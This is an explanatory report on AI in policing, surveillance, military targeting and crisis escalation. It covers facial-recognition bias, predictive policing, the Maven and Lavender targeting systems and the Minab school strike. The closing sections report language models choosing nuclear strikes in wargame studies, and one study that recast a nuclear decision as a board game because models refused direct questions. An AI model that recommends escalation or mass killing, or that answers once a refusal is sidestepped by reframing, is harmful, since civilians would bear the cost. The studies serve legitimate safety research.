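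The people at risk are those whose old custody photos come up because they look like the person police are searching for. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of the wrong top matches, although they made up only 7% of arrests. White men made up 69% of arrests but would be 29% of the wrong top matches.

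Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but creates another inequality, because the software then finds 99% of Asian men who are in the database but only 83% of Black men. It also gives the police fewer leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces got a measure against the bias overturned after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. Police have an incentive to object to such measures because detectives notice missing leads, while most of the harm from a false match falls on a stranger in the database.

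The live systems look fairer, at least at strict thresholds. Corsight's system showed no statistically significant difference between groups at its usual threshold, but only three volunteers set off a false alert, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. At a looser threshold, the difference was significant. London's NEC software behaved similarly in a 2023 test. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, false alerts affected Black people more often at low thresholds and disappeared at 0.64 and above. The fairness of these systems therefore depends partly on the threshold, which a police force can change.

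### From a wrong match to a wrongful arrest

The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a false face match by March 2026, most of them of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault because software linked him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, though video showed the suspect wasn't pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home.

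The nine known wrongful arrests are few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made through facial recognition in their first five years of using it. But other cases may never have come to light, because an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail or never learn that software picked them out. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the rate of wrongful arrest is high or low.

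Police forces say a person checks every match. In *Face Recognition*, his slides for a talk, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) explains why that check is weaker than it sounds. Investigators often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong and the reviewer must reject them all. Algorithms are now far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar ethnic group. The reviewer's task is also unusually hard because the software has picked the faces most like the suspect's from millions of photos.

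A witness may not help confirm a match either, because someone who saw the real culprit could honestly pick a close lookalike out of a line-up. The federation adds that in some cases police made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to agree with the software. Evidence unrelated to faces, such as a phone record placing the suspect elsewhere, is a much better check. In 2024, Detroit's police settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested for theft, and agreed not to arrest anyone on a face match alone.

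No comparable count exists for Britain. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, responded to the Cognitec test by saying that forces had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. It knew of no one harmed by the bias but thought this was due more to luck than to design.

### Predicting crime

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The best result for it comes from *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015). In Los Angeles, officers patrolled areas picked by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the method chosen at random each day. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts in the trials. Its patrols were associated with an average 7.4% fall in crime, while the analysts' patrols had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had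 helped found PredPol, a company that sold such software, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss.

Other results are much worse. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions the same company's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched reported crimes. Chicago's police instead tried to predict who would be involved in gun violence, and listed 426 residents as being at high risk. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for one. Officers seem to have treated those on the list as suspects rather than as people who might need help.

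Police records reflect where police have patrolled as well as where crime has occurred. Suppose two districts have equal drug use, but past patrols concentrated on one. That district has more recorded offences, so an algorithm that forecasts crime from those records sends more patrols there. Those patrols record more offences, which skews the next forecast further towards the same district. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

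That was a simulation. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined actual arrests in the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested between days when the algorithm guided patrols and days when analysts did. This suggests that the software added no new bias there, but it doesn't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts also worked from police records. Feedback is also likely to be weaker for burglary, which victims report, than for drug use, which police mostly have to find for themselves.

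### What surveillance does to dissent

The most detailed evidence on political control is the study of China by Beraja and colleagues. They asked whether local officials buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it works. From news databases they collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and from a government register they collected police contracts with facial recognition firms. For each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, they estimated:

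AI bought next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + other factors

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as wealth, and the quarter effect removes anything that happened across the whole country at once. With these removed, prefectures bought more than usual after more unrest than usual. β was about 0.20, so a rise in unrest of one standard deviation went with a rise in purchases of 0.20 standard deviations. This means about 18 extra incidents were followed by 0.7 of an extra contract, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

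Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether a protest happens in a particular place on a day when there are protests elsewhere in China. Unrest attributed to the weather had an even larger effect on purchases, with β between 0.35 and 0.38.

Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in Chinese prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases of similar software by bodies outside public security, such as public hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that police use of the technology reduced the unrest. Two years after a first contract of this political kind, the firms supplying the software were producing about 49% more of it, and their chance of starting to export had tripled. Police purchases meant to control protesters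 in China thus helped firms develop products for other governments.

The study doesn't show why unrest fell. Police may have arrested organisers, people may have stayed home out of fear, or officials may have spotted trouble early and calmed it. Its main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These make up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, where the state has used facial recognition widely against the Uyghur minority. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

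In democracies the more common worry is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or protest because someone may be watching. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence, and found that visits fell by nearly 30%. The timing is consistent with a chilling effect, but other changes in the news that summer may also have contributed, and a drop in reading doesn't show that people avoided protests.

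The evidence on facial recognition itself comes mostly from asking people what they would do. In a survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel's *Final Report on Live Facial Recognition* (2019), more than a third of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it. Some of them would surely go anyway. A convincing study would compare turnout at similar protests with and without cameras, ideally assigned at random, but no police force has run one. The size of the chilling effect in democracies is therefore unknown, though the Chinese results make it very unlikely that it is always zero.

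### What better accuracy cures, and what it makes worse

Defenders of the technology point out that many of the worst figures describe old software. In NIST's tests of searches among police mugshots, the error rate of the best systems fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. Cognitec says in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions have greatly reduced the bias, and that British police were several upgrades behind. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and says tests found settings at which it is highly accurate with no significant difference between groups. NIST found in 2019 that the algorithms that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate it tested.

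This is a good reply to complaints about mistaken identity. Better software would have spared Woodruff her 11 hours in custody if it had left her out of the results. It might not have helped Gatlin, because no algorithm can reliably recover a face that the camera didn't capture. The best system for matching mugshots misses about one true match in 500, but it misses about one in 30 when it compares kiosk photos with visa photos, and street footage is usually harder still. Total errors can also rise while the error rate falls. If the software makes half as many mistakes per search but police search four times as often, twice as many people suffer a false match.

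Greater accuracy makes some harms of AI surveillance worse, because they come from identifying people correctly. A government that wants to know who attended a protest gets a longer and more reliable list from better software. People who relied on anonymity in public, such as a journalist's source or a patient outside an abortion clinic, lose more of it with each improvement. Officials can also enforce a discriminatory law more thoroughly if they identify everyone correctly.

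ICE's facial recognition app raises concerns about both its errors and its correct matches. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* (2026) reports that the app returned two different wrong names for one detained woman. A perfectly accurate app would have prevented that, but it would also let agents check the immigration status of anyone whose face they can photograph. Whether that is an improvement depends on what one thinks of the checks. Similarly, London police made 925 stops in 2025 that led to no further action, even though nearly all of the facial recognition alerts there named the right person. Those people lost time because of whom the police had put on the watchlist and how officers chose to respond to the alerts.

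An argument based only on bias is weak against a future system that has none. People who think police should never scan crowds therefore need an objection that would hold even if the software were perfect.

### Can warrants, watchlist limits and audits contain the harm?

Many people who accept these dangers still oppose a ban. Gikay (2026), a legal academic at Brunel University, criticises proposals for blanket bans and moratoriums on facial recognition, and Amnesty International's call to prohibit predictive policing tools. The case for regulating instead is that each harm has a fairly specific remedy, and that a ban would end searches that find violent offenders.

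Requiring a warrant restores some of the effort that surveillance used to take. If officers must persuade a judge before they trace one person's movements through face or phone records, they can't do it to everyone. Warrants suit searches for a known person better than live cameras, because the camera software has to scan every passer-by to find the few on a watchlist, and a judge can't assess each passer-by beforehand.

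Limits on live facial recognition cameras have to cover both the watchlist and the data police keep. Restricting the watchlist to people wanted for serious offences would shorten it, cut false alerts in proportion and prevent a force from adding peaceful protesters. Deleting unmatched faces immediately would stop police from building a record of where everyone has been. Both rules are inexpensive, but they are also easy to relax later because the cameras and software stay in place and only a policy has to change. "Which laws already bind security uses of AI, and where do they stop?" covers how much of this the law already requires.

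The government commissioned tests of the Cognitec algorithm in late 2023 and bought a better one after they revealed bias. The audit worked in that respect, but its findings were disclosed too slowly. According to Liberty Investigates, the bias had been known for more than a year before the results were published in December 2025. The data protection regulator, whose job includes checking such systems, had heard of it only the week before, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and had to ask the Home Office for ["urgent clarity"]. Meanwhile, police forces could keep running 25,000 searches a month. If the laboratory had been required to send its results to the regulator and publish them within, say, 30 days, police would have found it much harder to keep the looser setting to get more suspects.

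## What has AI-assisted targeting meant for civilians in war?

Nobody can reverse an air strike on the wrong building, whereas a court can eventually free someone whom police software wrongly picked out. Civilians therefore depend on somebody noticing the mistake before a crew fires. There are several chances to notice it, because a strike comes at the end of a series of steps that the US military calls the kill chain.

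### From sensor data to a strike

Satellites, drones and intercepted phone calls supply the raw data. Analysts search it for possible targets, work out what each one is and rank them. Planners match targets with weapons. Lawyers and commanders review the plan, and a crew fires. Analysts then study what the strike did, and their findings inform the next round of targeting.

Maven, the main American targeting system, combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Air Force Times reports that it classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans. According to The Decoder, it bases its weapon recommendations partly on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and also evaluates the legal grounds for a strike.

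| Step | What AI can do | What a person needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Combine images, video and intercepted signals | Whether the data are recent |
| Identifying targets | Detect objects, link people to known suspects | Whether the target is what its label says |
| Ranking targets | Order them by military importance | Whether a strike would serve the campaign |
| Planning the strike | Recommend a weapon, assess legality | How many civilians are nearby |
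| Approving and firing | Steer some weapons to the target | Whether anything has changed since the plan |
| Assessing damage | Analyse the results | Who died, and whether the target was right |

Mistakes in the first two steps are the hardest to catch later. A lawyer who reviews a strike on a naval headquarters considers whether the law allows an attack on that kind of target. If the building is really a clinic, the strike can hit it even when the legal reasoning is flawless.

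Damage assessment could reveal such mistakes, but if analysts ask only whether the missile destroyed the building, they will record a strike on the wrong building as a success. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the decision afterwards.

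### How speed shortens the checks

The average time available to review a target is the total hours reviewers work divided by the number of targets. If 50 reviewers work ten hours each and have 100 targets to review, they can spend an average of five hours on each target. If software lengthens the list to 1,000 and the staff stays the same, the average falls to half an hour. With only five reviewers for those 1,000 targets, it would be three minutes.

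On the first day of the war with Iran, US forces struck a target about every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target may have taken much longer, since many people worked in parallel and started before the war. The Pentagon hasn't published how long anyone spent on a typical target. But preparing lists of proposed targets, which took staff hours in past conflicts, mostly took several minutes with Maven, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times.

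Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use AI targeting systems to produce as many targets as possible, which leaves operators very little time to review each one. An army could instead use the time these systems save to examine each target more carefully.

### Gaza

The most specific claims about review times come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10%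 were wrong.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, so five people could finish them in about a working week. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on the list should not have been there, and checking their sex would have removed only the women.

The 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, though Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls it a false positive rate. A false positive rate is the share of all uninvolved people who were wrongly marked. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so 3,700 mistakes would make that rate only about 0.2%.

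The Israeli army rejects this account. It says that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it assesses each strike to limit harm to civilians. The officers' description is consistent and detailed, so they are unlikely to have invented the procedure. But they mostly described the first weeks of the war, and outsiders have no records to check either version against.

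Some of the harm came from commanders' decisions about how many civilian deaths to accept, even when the target was correctly identified. The officers said that commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant, often at home with his family, that they expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. In *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (2025), Frenkel and Odenheimer reported that an AI tool for analysing phone calls helped to locate the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. The strikes killed him and more than 125 civilians.

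The scale of AI-assisted targeting has kept growing. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Israel has not said how many of these detections led to strikes or how many were wrong.

### Iran and the school in Minab

Claude, Anthropic's language model, was built into Maven when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post's report was based on unnamed people familiar with the system. It supports the claim that AI helped with the first day's roughly 1,000 targets, but doesn't show that AI found them all.

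The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two accounts may describe the same process, because a point of interest becomes a target when an analyst nominates it. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in the first week of the war that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using Claude.

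One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

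The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show the school walled off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system not connected to the main database. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image.

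No inquiry has established that AI chose the school or mistook it for a military building. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its investigation, so its findings are known only from officials who spoke anonymously. They told Bloomberg, in a story the Los Angeles Times carried, that the site was already mislabeled when it was entered into Maven and that it was among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says that it was not responsible for identifying flaws in the intelligence and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

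On this evidence, AI contributed to the strike mainly because people relied on it for a check it was not doing. The officials named other causes too. The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

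The wrong label was older than Maven's role in the war, so a planner working by hand from the same database might have approved the same strike. But anyone who studied a recent image for ten minutes would probably have seen a playground, and speed and misplaced trust made that check less likely.

### Ukraine and Sudan

Drones in Ukraine show a different relationship between AI and civilian harm. Many use AI to steer through the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones, but a person has usually picked the target. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reports that Ukrainian civilians describe drones hunting them as they shop or go to school, and that people still control these drones remotely. UN human rights monitors in Ukraine counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Pilots of these drones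 normally have a live view of the target, so mistaken identity can't easily explain so many casualties.

Better guidance would not protect civilians from a pilot who means to hit them. It could put them in more danger, because guidance modules let drones defeat the jamming that protects towns as well as soldiers. Ukrainian investigators say a Russian drone that killed three people chose its own target, but such cases are still unusual.

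In Sudan, a UN report from November 2026 attributed more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of the year, or over 1,100 people, to drone strikes. The figure covers every kind of drone, including those flown by hand, and Mother Jones gives no separate number for semi-autonomous ones. It is therefore strong evidence of the harm cheap drones do to civilians, but very weak evidence of the effect of AI.

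### Experiments on human checking

In most of these cases an army can truthfully say that a person approved the strike. Psychologists were studying how well people check automated systems long before the current ones existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to warn of an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Staff at Central Command reportedly made the same kind of mistake when they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

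*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), the largest experiment in a military setting, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could see advice from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

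This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could leave an officer worse at checking it than no introduction, though thorough training should help. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Trained officers might do better because they know the task, or worse because they are tired and their commander wants the list finished.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, whom a drone strike might kill, to make the stakes feel real. Participants then saw a rapid series of images labelled as enemies or allies and had to decide from memory whether to fire on one of them. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When the robot disagreed, participants changed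 their decision more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

The design of a review task also affects how carefully people check AI suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. An officer who can approve a target with one click but must write a justification to reject it has a similar incentive to approve.

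### What a human approval is worth

The value of a check depends on the share of mistakes it removes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes leaves 50. A second reviewer who works from different information and catches half of the rest leaves 25, and a third leaves about 12. If all three rely on the same faulty record, the second and third may catch nothing that the first missed. At Minab, analysts, planners and commanders could all have done their jobs carefully and still passed on the same wrong label.

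Independent information about a target is therefore more useful than additional approvals. The bill in Congress moves in this direction by requiring commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. But the outdated database entry on the school did not come from AI, so it might have satisfied the rule. Requiring a recent image would have been more useful in that case.

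Human checks sometimes work. CNN reported in September 2026 that an intelligence report from US special operations command, written partly with AI, had wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military planned to intercept the ship and already had aircraft in the air when further investigation showed that the report was false. In this case, someone had the time to go back to the evidence and the authority to stop the operation. Reviewers with only 20 seconds lack that time and authority, so their approval does little except record who was responsible.

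Removing the reviewer would not solve this problem. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. Even a weak human check may catch some cases that the weapon would miss because its designers did not anticipate them.

### The case that AI could spare civilians

People make deadly targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after American personnel misidentified the target. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. The crew might not have fired if they had trusted the computers more.

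There is also some evidence of how much harm better identification could prevent. Azmat Khan investigated the American air war against Islamic State, nearly all of which came before Maven, for *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). At the sites she and her colleagues visited, mistaken identity was a major factor in 17% of the incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian casualties. Software that never misidentified anything could have prevented a great deal of harm, though most of the casualties had other causes, such as a failure to notice that civilians were present. AI might help with that too, because it can keep watching a street for new arrivals after a human analyst has moved on to another screen.

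Supporters can even cite Minab as a reason to use more AI. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, several targeting experts hope that more AI could fix such problems, for example by automatically checking each target against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging any discrepancy for a person to investigate. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. The Los Angeles Times cites an unnamed person familiar with the work as saying that the feature has already caught some anomalies.

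This is the best argument for AI in targeting, and the feature could save many lives. But the technology does not protect civilians automatically. Palantir added the check only after the school strike, although Maven had been in use for years. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. He added that AI that merely copies current practice can speed up the kind of error he has seen most often, in which nobody challenges a false assumption.

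### Why the record cannot settle the question

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. The figures come from Airwars, which records civilian casualties, and are listed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is derived from the two above it.

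| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the old level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths came from more strikes, and the rest from strikes that were deadlier on average. The rise in strikes fits the worry that efficient targeting leads to more attacks. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by declaring it an area of active hostilities, and that alone could explain both changes. Nobody knows how many of the 153 strikes used AI, or what would have happened under the new rules without it.

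Secrecy makes it hard to assess AI's effect on civilians. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported is classified, and AI's part in a particular strike can stay hidden for years. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, an American helicopter attack on a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. According to Shabibi, the public learned only in 2026 that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The software correctly identified a vehicle but could not determine whether the men inside were a threat. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

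Investigators face the same obstacle at Minab. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to delay publishing the report until after the elections, although the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to give the report to lawmakers. That would clarify AI's role in one strike, but to learn whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians, researchers would need to know, for thousands of strikes, whether software proposed the target, how long a person reviewed it and who was killed.

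## Could AI make a crisis more likely to escalate?

The strikes on Gaza and Minab came in wars that leaders had already chosen to fight. AI could also affect whether a confrontation becomes a war, or whether a small war becomes a large one. AI has not yet clearly changed the outcome of a crisis between major powers, so the evidence consists of arguments about how it could, simulated crises, and experience with older automated systems.

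### How AI could escalate a crisis

The most familiar worry is that AI could act too fast for people to catch its mistakes. Suppose a frigate's crew has 40 seconds between detecting a missile and impact, so the captain lets software fire on its own, as crews already do with the Phalanx gun. The software mistakes a neighbouring country's patrol plane for a missile and shoots it down. Neither side wanted this, and the captain learns of it only after the plane's crew are dead. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that acting very fast can be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders may need to slow things down. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers argued in private for six days about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of them favoured an air strike at first, but Kennedy eventually announced a blockade.

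Automated systems on opposite sides can also trigger each other. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another's sales, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait. One fleet moves closer whenever the other switches on its targeting radar, and the other switches on its targeting radar whenever drones come closer. Each rule is sensible alone, but nobody has tested them together because both are secret. If each side answers every move with one 20% stronger, the twentieth response is 38 times as strong as the original move, whereas if each response is 20% weaker, the incident fades away. Speed determines whether 20 responses take three weeks or 20 seconds, but not whether they grow stronger or weaker. In 2010, a five-second pause in futures trading helped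 to stop the fall, but no equivalent authority can impose a pause on two navies.

A government may also use force more readily when none of its own soldiers are at risk. For example, a US president might want to bomb a militia's camp but fear that a pilot would be captured and shown on television. Drones remove that risk, so the president orders the strike. The militia's foreign sponsor could then fire missiles at a US base, starting a larger conflict that the president would have avoided if the strike had required pilots.

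The last mechanism is uncertainty about what an opponent's system can do and whether anyone intended what it did. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which an American AI weapon near the Taiwan Strait misfires and causes casualties among Chinese maritime militia. Washington could truthfully call this an accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack, so Beijing has little reason to believe it. Capabilities are also hard to judge, because software updates don't show up in satellite images the way tanks do. If a country suspects that its rival's new software can find its hidden missiles, it might move them or prepare them for launch, which could look like preparation for an attack.

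### Crisis games with language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one language model at a time play all eight countries in a fictional world. Each game lasted 14 turns, one per simulated day, and the countries chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In some runs the escalation score jumped unpredictably by more than half in a single turn.

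GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21% of its actions in the calm world, which works out at 1.2 nuclear strikes per run because the eight countries took so many actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions, and justified one with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

These games had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts to play a Taiwan Strait game in 48 teams. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the game's AI weapon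 handle targeting. The models were also poor at imitating particular people, as describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The action did not have to match the announcement. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and the exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

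The 95% may be too high, because it counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the scale, and two of the higher actions are only threats to destroy cities. Payne says that on three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games, and no nuclear strike followed in any of them, the share would fall to 81%.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model, Gemini, chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that gave nuclear moves a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that both games then ended immediately. The players had no chance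 to explain the accident or step back, and whether they would have done so is the most useful thing to know.

Later tests have used newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. On questions about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game where the opponent could not retaliate and a nuclear launch always won. Five launched in nearly every version. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time with the English prompt and 17% of the time with the same prompt in Japanese.

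| Test | What the percentage counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, four models with safety training | Actions | 0–0.21% |
| Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 without it | Actions | About 7% |
| Payne, three models | Games in which either side reached that level | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues, eight models | Answers to separate questions | Under 2% |
| Touchent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sides level | Single decisions, in English | 93% |
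| Touchent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sides level | Single decisions, in Japanese | 17% |

These figures look contradictory partly because they count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include one. That is still far below 95%, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers designed the games.

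### How the design shapes the result

In Payne's games, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side could win by gaining enough of it. The briefings also discouraged restraint. One included the line "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and others included warnings that the player would lose its allies if it backed down. GPT-5.2 escalated further when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it typically went as far as moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it won 75% of its games.

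Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and his prompt did not mention civilians. He presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. A launch in this test therefore shows that a model will play to win a game. It is weaker evidence that the model would recommend killing millions of people. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In a version where Claude Sonnet's side was already winning, adding an instruction to reason only in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

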